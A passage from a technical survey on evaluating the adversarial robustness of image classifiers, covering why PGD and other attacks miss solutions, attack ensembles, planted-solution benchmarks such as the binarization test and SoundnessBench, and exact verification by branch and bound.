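Some searches failed because testers stopped them too soon. The original evaluation of the thermometer encoding defence used seven attack steps, and that of an ensemble of deliberately diverse networks used ten. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at ε = 8 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps, but mention a case that needed a million. A simple check is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often.

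### Local minima

A search can also get stuck even when its gradients are accurate and it has plenty of steps. Deep neural rejection, for example, adds a class for suspicious inputs. A search that moves away from the correct class can end up among rejected inputs and stay there, because every small move leads to another rejected input. Pintor and colleagues changed the loss to steer the search away from the rejection class.

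The usual remedy is to restart the search from random points, and Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten is effective. Another is to target each wrong class in turn. Each target gives a different loss with different local minima, so if the search gets stuck when targeting "dog", it may still succeed when targeting "truck".

### Searching the wrong model and returning the wrong point

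The designers of a JPEG-compression defence could not compute a gradient through the compression, so they attacked the network alone and then fed the resulting images to the full system. An image made this way may no longer fool the network once the compression alters it. The original test of the denoising defence that fell from 75% to 0% had the same fault. That denoiser was fully differentiable, so Uesato and colleagues needed only ordinary PGD on the whole system to break the defence.

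A search can target the complete system and still minimize the wrong quantity. *PixelDefend* also proposed flagging any image to which its generative model assigns a low probability. This detector caught 99.7% of adversarial images made by an attacker who ignored it, but none once Uesato and colleagues added the image's improbability to the attack loss. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls a loss inconsistent if reaching its best possible value doesn't guarantee a successful attack, a flaw that better optimization can't fix.

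Finally, a search can find a solution and then discard it. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point of a run, even if an earlier point had been adversarial and the last one was not. This rarely matters on a smooth loss surface, but on a jagged one the next step can land on a point that is no longer adversarial. When they repeated the original attack on k-Winners-Take-All, it discarded a solution in this way on 23% of the images.

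### What the repairs changed

Pintor and colleagues turned these faults into six automatic indicators. They raise a warning if

- the gradient is zero or its computation fails,
- the loss varies by 10% or more between an input and its immediate neighbours,
- the run passed through an adversarial input but returned something else,
- the loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps,
- the result fools a stand-in model but not the real one, or
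- the attack fails even with no limit on the change.

They applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 test images for each, and repaired the attacks accordingly. For comparison, they ran Auto-PGD with each of its two losses. The table gives the lower of the two Auto-PGD results.

| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, Auto-PGD | Accuracy, repaired attack |
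|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | saturated loss | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | jagged surface, last point returned | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | random gradients, last point returned | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | ten steps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector from *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* | tiny gradients, too few steps | 77% | 3% | 1% |
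| JPEG compression | attack on the model without compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | too few steps, local minima | 75% | 2% | 3% |

No indicator gave a warning when PGD was run on an ordinary network, which had 0% accuracy under attack, or on an adversarially trained one, which had 48%. However, Pintor and colleagues chose most of the defences they tested because others had already shown that the original tests were wrong. The results therefore show that the indicators can detect known faults, but not how often they would detect unknown ones.

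They also ran Auto-PGD without a limit on perturbation size on six published robust models, and it failed on two to ten of the ten images tested per model. They conclude that the models' reported accuracies are unreliable. The failures are a reason to suspect those accuracies, but an unlimited search goes through regions that a search within ε = 8 never enters, so getting stuck there doesn't show that the limited search missed an adversarial input.

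### Symptoms of a weak search

Several warning signs, collected by Athalye and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues, need no knowledge of the cause. On a single image of a deterministic model, each of these is proof that a search missed a solution:

| Observation | Why it proves a miss |
|---|---|
| Random noise, a one-step attack or a gradient-free search succeeds where PGD failed | The other search found a solution in the same allowed set |
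| An attack succeeds at ε = 4, but PGD fails at ε = 8 | The larger set contains everything in the smaller one |
| PGD fails with no limit at all | The allowed set now includes images of every other class |
| PGD succeeds only after the tester doubles the number of steps | The shorter run stopped before it reached the solution |

PGD may succeed on more images than random noise does and still fail on some where random noise succeeds. An average success rate can hide these failures, so Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image.

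An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who has never seen it. When the attacker with full access does worse, that is a sign that the gradient search is failing, and designers sometimes publish such results without recognizing this. Adversarially trained thermometer encoding kept 80% accuracy under its designers' direct attack, but only 67% on images made to fool a different network.

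The search may still be weak if none of these symptoms appears. Most of them appear only when a second search succeeds where the first failed, so they give no warning if both searches miss the same solution. Carlini and colleagues point out, for example, that randomized models also defeat most gradient-free attacks. In the two-valley example, a run that ends at 0.50 has converged, so doubling its steps changes nothing. A search of 100 random samples would miss the narrow stretch of solutions about 63% of the time, and the odds can be far worse in thousands of dimensions. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", and expect that some completely ineffective defences would pass it.

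### Ensembles of attacks

Different attacks fail for different reasons, so a tester can run several and count an image as robust only if all of them fail. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack does this with four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using the difference of logits ratio aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches without gradients. The tester doesn't choose any settings, so AutoAttack can't fail because the tester chose them badly.

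In 2020, Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on models from 35 papers, and for 13 models it cut the reported robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack, and it soon became the standard measure. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard covered more than 120 defences and listed each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy known from any attack. The second number is needed because other attacks sometimes find adversarial inputs that AutoAttack misses.

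In the table of repaired attacks, Auto-PGD alone matched or nearly matched the repaired attack on the four defences where the loss or the steps were at fault. It did much worse on k-Winners-Take-All, random transformations and JPEG compression, where the attacker has to deal with a particular part of the defence. The choice of loss also mattered. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left defensive distillation at 99% and the detector at 3%, while the other loss left them at 0% and 68%.

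### Attacks built for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after studying the defence. Tramèr and colleagues say that the share of defence papers that tried one rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had passed their designers' adaptive attacks, and broke every one. Most ended up no more robust than the undefended model. Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they picked them before knowing the results and left none out.

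The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those the defences' designers had tried. A typical attack used ordinary gradient descent on a better loss, aimed at the one or two components the defence depended on. Against several detectors, for example, the attack searched for an input that produces the same activity in one of the network's inner layers as a normal image from another class. The detector then has little basis for distinguishing the attack from a normal image.

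No single attack would have worked against all thirteen defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The strength of such a test therefore depends on its designer's skill and effort. If the attack fails, there is no general way to tell whether a better one would have succeeded.

### The same attack in different code

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps. The benchmark scored each run by the best point it found, so returning the last point instead could not lower an attack's score.

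Each attack was scored against the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found for each image. An attack scores 100% if it always matches this best known value and 0% if it never succeeds within the range tested. The best attacks came close to 100%, but none reached it, so each missed some smaller changes that others found. The leading L∞ attack on CIFAR-10, a version of Auto-PGD aimed at several wrong classes, scored 97.6%.

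Scores differed far more between implementations of the same attack than between the leading attacks. Auto-PGD under the L1 distance, which adds up the changes to all coordinates, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and 26% in the popular library ART. The library used five random starts instead of one, which exhausted the budget before the search could try smaller changes. Restarts help when added to a full-length run, but here they replaced part of it. On ImageNet under L∞, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy loss by default, while the library used the difference of logits ratio loss.

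They also found five programming errors, some of which crashed the attack. A tester will notice a crash, but a poor default setting inflates robust accuracy while producing a result that looks normal.

These scores date from 2024 and compare attacks only with one another. If all 102 implementations missed the same smaller change, the best known value would be wrong and every score would be too high.

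## How often do attacks find solutions that were planted?

If a tester plants a solution in every network, every failed attack is a miss. Suppose a tester builds 500 networks that each have at least one adversarial input in the allowed set, and an attack succeeds on 400 of them. The attack's recall is 80%, and its miss probability on these networks is 20%. If the 500 networks were ordinary ones, the tester couldn't tell how many of the 100 failures were misses, because some of the networks might have no adversarial input to find.

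Researchers first planted adversarial inputs to trap attackers, but this defence failed. Zimmermann and colleagues later planted them to test attacks.

### The binarization test

Most image classifiers have two parts. The feature extractor, which is every layer except the last, turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The readout, which is the last layer, computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of the features. The binarization test keeps the extractor and replaces the readout with a new one that has only two classes. For each test image x₀, the tester does the following:

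1. Draw random images from inside the allowed set, stopping a little short of its edge, and add x₀ itself. These are the inner samples.
2. Draw one or more random images on the edge, at the full distance ε from x₀. These are the planted solutions.
3. Run all of these images through the unchanged feature extractor.
4. Train a linear readout on the features, with class 0 for the inner samples and class 1 for the planted solutions. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
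5. Run the original attack on the new network, starting from x₀, and record whether it finds an allowed input in class 1.
6. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries, and record whether any of them is in class 1.

The new network puts x₀ in class 0 and the planted point in class 1, so an adversarial input must exist. The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds one. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%.

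The tester keeps the feature extractor because defences usually interfere with the search there. If its layers shatter or shrink the gradient in the original model, they do the same in the test network. Zimmermann and colleagues also rescaled the new readout so that its logits matched the range of the original ones, since very large or very small logits can make a weak attack fail on their own. Without the inner samples, the test could be too easy, because the readout could put the border between the classes right next to x₀, where almost any step might cross it.

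The test used 512 CIFAR-10 images and, for most defences, 999 random inner samples and one planted point per image. All the defences used the L∞ distance, so the allowed set was a box. The planted point was at one of the box's corners, where every coordinate has changed by the full ε. A box in 3,072 dimensions has about 10⁹²⁵ corners, but the attack doesn't have to find the planted one, because the readout may put many other points in class 1 too. The success rate of random search gives a rough idea of how many.

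When a defence includes a detector, a successful attack must also get past the detector, so the tester redraws each planted point until the detector accepts it. But the detector may reject almost nothing in the test network, and then an attack that ignores it would pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, which an attack must also pass. In this test, the detector flags the planted points, and the attack has to find an input that the detector flags.

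### Eleven failures in thirteen evaluations

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, using each designer's own attack code and settings. Eleven of the attacks failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, but for the other two, the test gave the first sign of a problem.

A training method by Sarkar and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. In the binarization test, its attack found a solution for only 4% of the images, although every image had at least one. Zimmermann and colleagues then found a mistake in the code. It did not freeze the data statistics that batch normalization layers use to rescale a network's internal values, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. After they froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found a solution for every image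 in the test and reduced the original defence's robust accuracy to at most 1%.

The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues, with a reported robust accuracy of 99%. Their attack targeted only the classifier, not the detector, and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a PGD attack that fools the classifier while imitating the features of a normal image. It scored 99% and reduced the robust accuracy to below 12%.

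### Where the test and the truth disagree

By the end, Zimmermann and colleagues had two attacks for each defence, the original one and a stronger one that had broken it:

| | Passed the test | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, which overstated robustness | 2 | 11 |
| Stronger attack, which broke the defence | 9 | 4 |

One of the two flawed evaluations that passed was for an ensemble of networks with different numerical precision. The attack itself worked, but the designers had called it incorrectly. It tried to move each image away from the class the model predicted instead of the true class. If the model had already misclassified an image, the attack could correct the mistake, and the image then counted as robust. The test can't detect this fault, because the two-class network always classifies x₀ correctly, so the predicted and true classes are the same.

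The other was for a defence called feature scattering, where the test was too easy. Random search found a solution for more than 75% of the images, even though Zimmermann and colleagues had used 9,999 inner samples instead of 999. Success on such a network is very little evidence that a gradient attack is effective.

The four stronger attacks that failed the test missed planted solutions, but they had already broken the defences they were aimed at by finding many adversarial inputs that nobody had planted. For at least two of the four, Zimmermann and colleagues suspect or know that a better attack is possible. A failed test therefore proves that the attack misses solutions in a network with the same feature extractor, but not that the defence works or that the attack is useless against it.

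### Setting the difficulty

The tester can make the test harder by using more inner samples, which force the readout to put more of the allowed set in class 0. Planting more solutions makes it easier. The tester can also shift the border between the classes, because many borders separate the same samples perfectly. The closer the border lies to the planted point, the less room there is for solutions.

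Zimmermann and colleagues moved this border for a defence by Mustafa and colleagues and ran three attacks at each setting:

| Attack | Robust accuracy of the real defence | Test score as the border nears the planted point |
|---|---|---|
| Original PGD | 32.32% | falls |
| Auto-PGD | 8.16% | falls |
| FAB | 0.71% | stays at 100% |

Only the attack that was strongest against the real defence kept finding the planted solutions as the test got harder. This result covers just one defence and three attacks, but it suggests that a well-tuned test can show which attack is stronger. If the border is too far from the planted point, all three attacks look good.

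A test can also be too hard, because planted solutions may be more difficult to find than natural ones. A good attack would then fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest settings and relaxing them until the attack finds nearly every solution. If no setting allows this, the attack fails the test. Otherwise, the tester compares the attack's score with that of random search. If random search does almost as well, the attack is probably weak.

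A test score therefore depends on how hard the test is as well as on the attack. The 4% in the first example applies to one set of planted points, and a different border or number of inner samples could have changed it.

### Solutions made to be missed

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted solutions in *SoundnessBench* that they wanted attacks to miss. They were testing verifiers, programs that try to prove that an allowed set contains no adversarial input. A verifier with a bug can produce a false proof, which may go unnoticed if no attack finds a counterexample. In a 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of one benchmark. No other entrant could find a counterexample, but those results later turned out to be unsound.

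Many verifiers run a quick attack before they attempt a proof. If the attack finds the planted solution, the verifier never starts the proof, and any bug in its proof procedure stays hidden. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained small networks to misclassify a few chosen points while resisting PGD everywhere else.

The inputs were lists of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, each list with a random label of 0 or 1. Every network had 20 of these inputs, ten with a planted solution. Zhou and colleagues placed each solution close to a corner of the box by changing every coordinate of the input by 98% to 100% of ε, up or down at random. The other ten inputs had none, so that developers of verifiers could not assume that every instance had a planted solution.

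The training loss has two parts:

L = L_planted + L_robust

The loss term L_planted trains the network to misclassify the planted points. In terms of the margin m, it is essentially the average of max(0, m(x′) + 0.01) over the planted points x′. It reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so minimizing it does not increase the lead further. Zhou and colleagues found that a much larger lead tends to make the planted points easier for attacks to find.

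L_robust is adversarial training, with a new PGD search around all 20 inputs in each round. It conflicts with L_planted because the planted points lie in the regions that L_robust is supposed to make safe. When Zhou and colleagues trained only on the latest PGD results, the network often began misclassifying points from earlier rounds again. They solved this by storing the perturbations from the last 300 rounds for each input and training on all of them together.

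Both techniques were necessary. The table gives the average number of planted solutions per network, out of ten, that attacks failed to find. Each average covers four settings with five networks each.

| Training method | Hidden solutions per network |
|---|---|
| Window of 300 rounds, capped lead | 7.4 |
| Window of 100 rounds, capped lead | 5.6 |
| Window of 10 rounds or 1 round, capped lead | 0 |
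| Window of 300 rounds, no cap | 0.7 |

### What the hidden solutions withstood

The finished benchmark has 26 networks of nine designs, including convolutional networks and small vision transformers. Zhou and colleagues planted 260 solutions, and the networks misclassified all of them as intended. They then attacked every input with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of PGD at 5,000 steps each. For 206 of the 260 inputs, neither attack found any adversarial input in the allowed set, and they kept only those planted solutions. A tester who relied on these attacks would report 100% robust accuracy on those 206 inputs, although the true value is zero.

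In two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the planted points were from the nearest correctly classified input. The average L∞ distance was 0.00026 in a network with ε = 0.5 and 0.00073 in one with ε = 0.2. The first network has 25 input coordinates, so a cube that reaches 0.00026 in each direction would fill about one part in 10⁸² of its allowed set. This only roughly indicates the size of the actual pocket of solutions, which may extend further in some directions. A small pocket can still have a wide basin of attraction, but training probably shrank the basins too, because L_robust penalizes the network whenever PGD reaches a misclassified point.

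Verifiers found counterexamples for a minority of the 206 inputs, in six of the nine network designs. For one network, the verifier α,β-CROWN found solutions for 56% to 67% of the planted inputs, depending on the random seed. Zhou and colleagues attribute this variation to the random starting points of the verifier's own PGD attack. PGD can apparently find some solutions that it missed in 1,000 restarts.

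### False proofs

The benchmark exposed bugs in three verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs that some networks with average pooling were robust on inputs that had planted solutions. Both rely on the same software library, which wrongly treated two settings of the pooling layer as always equal. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs on three other networks, and the cause remains unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false results.

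Zhou and colleagues also put bugs into two verifiers to see how serious a bug has to be before the benchmark reveals it. A verifier splits a hard problem into many smaller ones, and the bugs made it skip some of these at random. The first false proof appeared only when it skipped 38% to 45% of the new subproblems at each round of splitting, so a verifier with a milder bug of this kind could pass.

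SoundnessBench has since become part of the annual competition for verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with one type of network, in which every instance has a solution. Verifiers earned 10 points for a correct answer and nothing for a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The 2026 version had two networks and 60 instances (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

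In 2025, α,β-CROWN entered all 16 benchmarks of the main track, including SoundnessBench, and gave no answer that the organizers counted as wrong. In 2026, PyRAT and a newcomer, Vibecheck, did the same on every benchmark of that track. A verifier can achieve this without finding any planted solutions, because it loses no points when it runs out of time. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed SoundnessBench in both years. When verifiers disagreed, the organizers counted a claimed counterexample as correct only if the tool could produce a valid one. Both reports say that future competitions may use known answers as the ground truth. Until then, a false proof may escape a penalty if no other tool finds the planted solution.

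Another benchmark in the competition, SAT ReLU, also has known answers. Its designer turned 100 logical formulas into networks. Each network has an adversarial input exactly when some choice of true and false values makes its formula true, which is the case for half of the formulas. In SoundnessBench, by contrast, inputs without a planted solution might still have a natural one that nobody has found.

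### Are planted solutions as hard to find as natural ones?

SoundnessBench proves that a small network made of standard layers can have adversarial inputs that PGD and AutoAttack both miss, even with a great deal of computation. It does not estimate how often attacks miss natural solutions. The attacks used to select the 206 planted solutions have a recall of zero on them because Zhou and colleagues discarded every case in which those attacks succeeded. Before selection, the attacks found an adversarial input for 54 of the 260 planted cases (21%), but this rate mainly reflects how well the training had hidden the solutions.

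The experiments with shorter windows offer a little evidence that ordinary training doesn't easily produce such inputs. A window of one round amounts to standard adversarial training plus the loss for the planted points, and none of the 20 networks trained this way had a planted solution that stayed hidden. But these networks were tiny and had to memorize random labels, so the result may not apply to real image classifiers.

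The binarization test measures recall, and its planted points don't have to survive an attack first. But the recall applies to natural solutions only if they are as hard to find as the planted ones, and they may be easier or harder. The new readout has to separate two kinds of random noise using features the network learned for telling cats from dogs. Small changes along those features may affect the original classes much more than the new ones, which would make natural solutions easier to find. However, the new readout may put a large part of the allowed set in class 1, which would make planted solutions easier to find.

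In Zimmermann and colleagues' results, planted solutions were sometimes harder to find than natural ones and sometimes easier. The four stronger attacks broke real defences but missed planted solutions. With feature scattering, even random search found most of the planted solutions, while the designers' attack on the real defence missed many natural ones. When researchers plant trigger phrases in a language model to test a search over text, those phrases can also be harder or easier to find than natural ones.

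A low score is still a good reason to distrust an evaluation, as the two newly broken defences show, but a high score is harder to interpret. Suppose an attack misses 1% of planted solutions. Of the images with natural solutions, suppose 90% have ones that are just as easy to find, while the other 10% have only solutions as well hidden as those in SoundnessBench, which the attack always misses. The attack would then fail on 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9% of these images, about eleven times its miss rate on planted solutions. Planting more solutions of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but would not reveal the images that have only well-hidden solutions.

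## What do exact verifiers find that gradient attacks miss?

A complete verifier lets a tester check an attack against adversarial inputs that occur naturally, rather than ones the tester planted. Given enough time, the verifier either finds an adversarial input or proves that the allowed set contains none, so the tester learns whether a failed attack missed an adversarial input or had none to find.

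### A network with two hidden units

A hidden unit in a ReLU network is off when it outputs zero and on otherwise. Fixing the state of every unit picks out one of the network's linear regions, where standard software can find the lowest margin. But n hidden units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, about 10³⁰ for 100 units, so a verifier has to rule out many at a time.

Take a network with one input x, an allowed set from −1 to 1, and two hidden units, A and B:

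A = max(0, −x)

B = max(0, x − 0.6)

m(x) = 0.6 − 0.5A − 2B

| Input | A | B | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | on | off | 0.1, at x = −1 |
| 0 to 0.6 | off | off | 0.6 |
| 0.6 to 1 | off | on | −0.2, at x = 1 |

The solutions are the points above 0.9. PGD reaches them only if it starts above 0.6, which happens in 20% of runs. If it starts below 0, it moves to −1 and stops at a margin of 0.1. If it starts between 0 and 0.6, it doesn't move, because the slope there is zero.

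A verifier can settle the question without listing every combination:

1. It bounds the margin over the whole allowed set. A is at most 1 and B is at most 0.4, so the margin is at least 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.7. This is negative, so a solution may exist. The bound is too pessimistic because A = 1 requires x = −1, while B = 0.4 requires x = 1.
2. It splits the problem into two cases, A on and A off.
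3. If A is on, x is at most 0, so B must be off. The margin is then at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the verifier discards this case.
4. If A is off, x is at least 0, and the margin is at least 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The verifier tries the input that gives this bound, x = 1, in the real network. The margin there really is −0.2, so it has found an adversarial input.

This method is called branch and bound. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes a verifier that also searches for counterexamples by testing the inputs that produce its bounds. If x = 1 had not been a counterexample, the verifier would have split B as well. If B had a weight of −1 instead of −2, the two cases would have bounds of 0.1 and 0.2, so the verifier would have proved that no counterexample exists.

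Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits a verifier needs. The bounds above do not account for A and B depending on the same x. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Its output is then at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line between the two ends of its graph. In the example, this gives A ≤ (1 − x)/2 and B ≤ 0.2(1 + x), so the margin is at least −0.05 − 0.15x. The minimum of this lower bound is −0.2, at x = 1, which is the exact answer without any split. In deeper networks, loose bounds in one layer loosen those in the next, so verifiers usually have to both tighten bounds and split.

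Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the whole problem as a set of linear constraints with on/off switches. For a ReLU with output h, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ z − l(1 − s)

where the switch s is 0 or 1. Setting s to 0 forces h to be 0, and setting it to 1 forces h to equal z. If s may take any value in between, the constraints reduce to the straight-line bound. A unit whose input is always positive or always negative within the allowed set needs no switch. The difficulty therefore depends mainly on the number of unstable units, which can be either on or off.

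*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out that the approach works for any network whose outputs one can bound suitably, not just ReLU networks.

### How far attacks are from the nearest solution

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a verifier called Reluplex to measure how close an attack gets to the nearest adversarial input. Their network for handwritten digits had three layers of 24 hidden units and about 20,000 weights. They tried to make it misclassify each of ten images as each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 90 tasks. For each task, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack and then used Reluplex repeatedly to check whether a closer adversarial input existed, until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001. They did the same for an adversarially trained version of the network.

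| Network and distance | Tasks solved | Attack's average distance | Proven minimum, average | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

A gap like this causes a miss only if ε falls inside it. If the nearest adversarial input is at a distance of 0.193 and the nearest one the attack finds is at 0.211, a tester who relies on the attack and sets ε to 0.2 will wrongly count the image as robust.

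The gaps on individual images can be larger than the averages. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the nearest solutions were 21% to 47% closer than the attack's. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest solution, then settled in a worse local minimum. When the researchers started it a small step from the original image toward the nearest solution, it converged to that solution. Starting it a small step in a random direction did not help much. Targeting other digits is not a reliable fix either, because an attack that did badly for one wrong digit often did badly for others on the same image.

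Carlini and colleagues read the averages as support for the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that gradient attacks find nearly the best points. They also found no sign that adversarial training made the attack less accurate. On the 35 tasks that Reluplex solved for both networks, the average gap was 12% on the ordinary network and 11% on the adversarially trained one, while the average minimum distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165. But the network had only 72 hidden units, and Reluplex left more than half of the L∞ tasks on the ordinary version unsolved. The gaps on those tasks could be larger or smaller.

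### How many vulnerable images PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues used a fixed limit ε, so they could count misses directly. For five digit classifiers, their verifier determined whether each of the 10,000 test images had an adversarial input within that limit. The table calls images that do "vulnerable" and leaves out images that a network gets wrong without any attack. The counts are calculated from the published error rates.

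| Training | Hidden units | ε | Vulnerable images | Missed by PGD | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 400 | 0.1 | 572 | 71 | 12% |
| For verifiability | 4,804 | 0.1 | 249 | 27 | 11% |
| For verifiability | 4,804 | 0.2 | 645 | 114 | 18% |
| For verifiability | 4,804 | 0.3 | 1,439 | 309 | 21% |
| For verifiability | 4,804 | 0.4 | 2,285 | 976 | 43% |

Training for verifiability minimizes a provable upper bound on the loss. The last four networks have the same design, but each was trained for its own ε.

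PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest adversarial input was close to the original image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε. Tjeng and colleagues had expected a decline because, when the nearest adversarial input is farther away, adversarial inputs and their basins of attraction probably fill less of the allowed set. They also noted that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial inputs all lie at distances just below ε, much as the planted ones in SoundnessBench do.

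In their analysis of the misses, Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD only once on each image, from a random starting point. A much stronger search might have found most of the missed solutions, and later results on two of their other networks suggest that it would have.

### Images that survive 500 restarts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, attacked eight models with two versions of PGD (1,000 steps and 500 restarts each) and with AutoAttack. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the images that no attack had broken. Each image that a model classifies correctly was therefore broken by an attack, proved safe, or left undecided. Models A and B classify handwritten digits, and the others classify CIFAR-10 images.

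| Model | ε | Broken | Proved safe | Undecided | Undecided images broken later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 |
| B | 0.3 | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 32 |
| C | 2/255 | 1,664 | 4,748 | 151 | 3 |
| D | 2/255 | 1,643 | 4,965 | 265 | 1 |
| E | 2/255 | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 | 6 |
| F | 2/255 | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 | 26 |
| G | 2/255 | 1,071 | 5,015 | 0 | – |
| H | 8/255 | 463 | 2,243 | 1 | – |

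The last column comes from a new attack that searches over the states of the hidden units instead of over pixels. It fixes the states of some units and computes a lower bound on the margin for thousands of such combinations at once. It discards combinations with a positive bound and concentrates on those with the lowest bounds. It also collects inputs that almost fool the model. If a unit has the same state for most of these inputs, the attack can fix that state. If the state varies, an exact solver tries both. Running PGD from these inputs did not help, because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimized them.

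The new attack broke 88 of the 3,200 undecided images on models A to F. Six other attacks, some with larger budgets than usual, broke at most seven each. But the new attack's successes took 36 to 167 seconds on average, depending on the model, while gradient attacks often take a few seconds. Zhang and colleagues intend it for models whose robustness someone needs to know precisely, not for large vision models that no verifier can handle.

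### Why only undecided images can hide misses

Any vulnerable images that the attacks missed must be among the undecided ones, which the attacks did not break and the verifier did not prove safe. Let A be the number of images the attacks broke, U the number undecided, and K the number of undecided images that a later search broke. The share of vulnerable images that the attacks missed is then at least K/(A + K) and at most U/(A + U).

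For model A, this range is 1.3% to 2.9%. For model B, it is 1.4% to 21%, and for model E it is 0.3% to 31%. The attacks may have missed very little on all of these models, but the ranges for B and E are too wide to tell. The upper limit would be correct only if every undecided image were vulnerable. We can't tell from the 88 successes how many are vulnerable, because the new attack can also miss solutions.

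Models G and H come from the earlier study by Tjeng and colleagues, so they show how much the stronger attacks helped:

| Model | Hidden units | Broken by the earlier PGD attack | Broken by the stronger attacks | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 6,244 | 909 | 1,071 | 0 |
| H | 107,496 | 359 | 463 | 1 |

On model G, the earlier attack missed 15% of the vulnerable images and the stronger attacks missed none. On model H, the stronger attacks missed at most one image. At least on these two models, gradient-based attacks and AutoAttack could find adversarial inputs for almost every vulnerable image, and the earlier attack's misses came from a weak search.

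All of this depends on the proofs being correct, and some of those on SoundnessBench were not. Rounding can also matter, since many verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic while real networks run with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues explain that the 2026 verification competition tightened its rules for this reason. A counterexample must now lie strictly within the allowed set, and if it violates the required output only within a tolerance of 0.0001, it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof.

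### Where verification runs out of time

A complete verifier with a time limit can leave some images undecided, and the number depends heavily on how the classifier was trained. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers of the same design, each with 4,804 hidden units. In the one trained for verifiability, an average of 121 units were unstable, and the verifier settled every image, taking 3.5 seconds on average. In the adversarially trained one, an average of 546 units were unstable, and the verifier took 136 seconds on average and left 300 images undecided at a limit of 20 minutes each. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reports more generally that each split simplifies the problem less when many units are unstable.

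Current verifiers are much faster, but the problem remains. Ladner and colleagues give results for six recent image classifiers, all trained for verifiability. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. The table gives shares of all test images. The broken share is the network's ordinary accuracy minus the other two shares.

| Data and ε | Network | Proved safe | Broken | Undecided |
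|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.0% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.3% | 10.8% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.5% | 20.4% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.6% | 21.8% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.8% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
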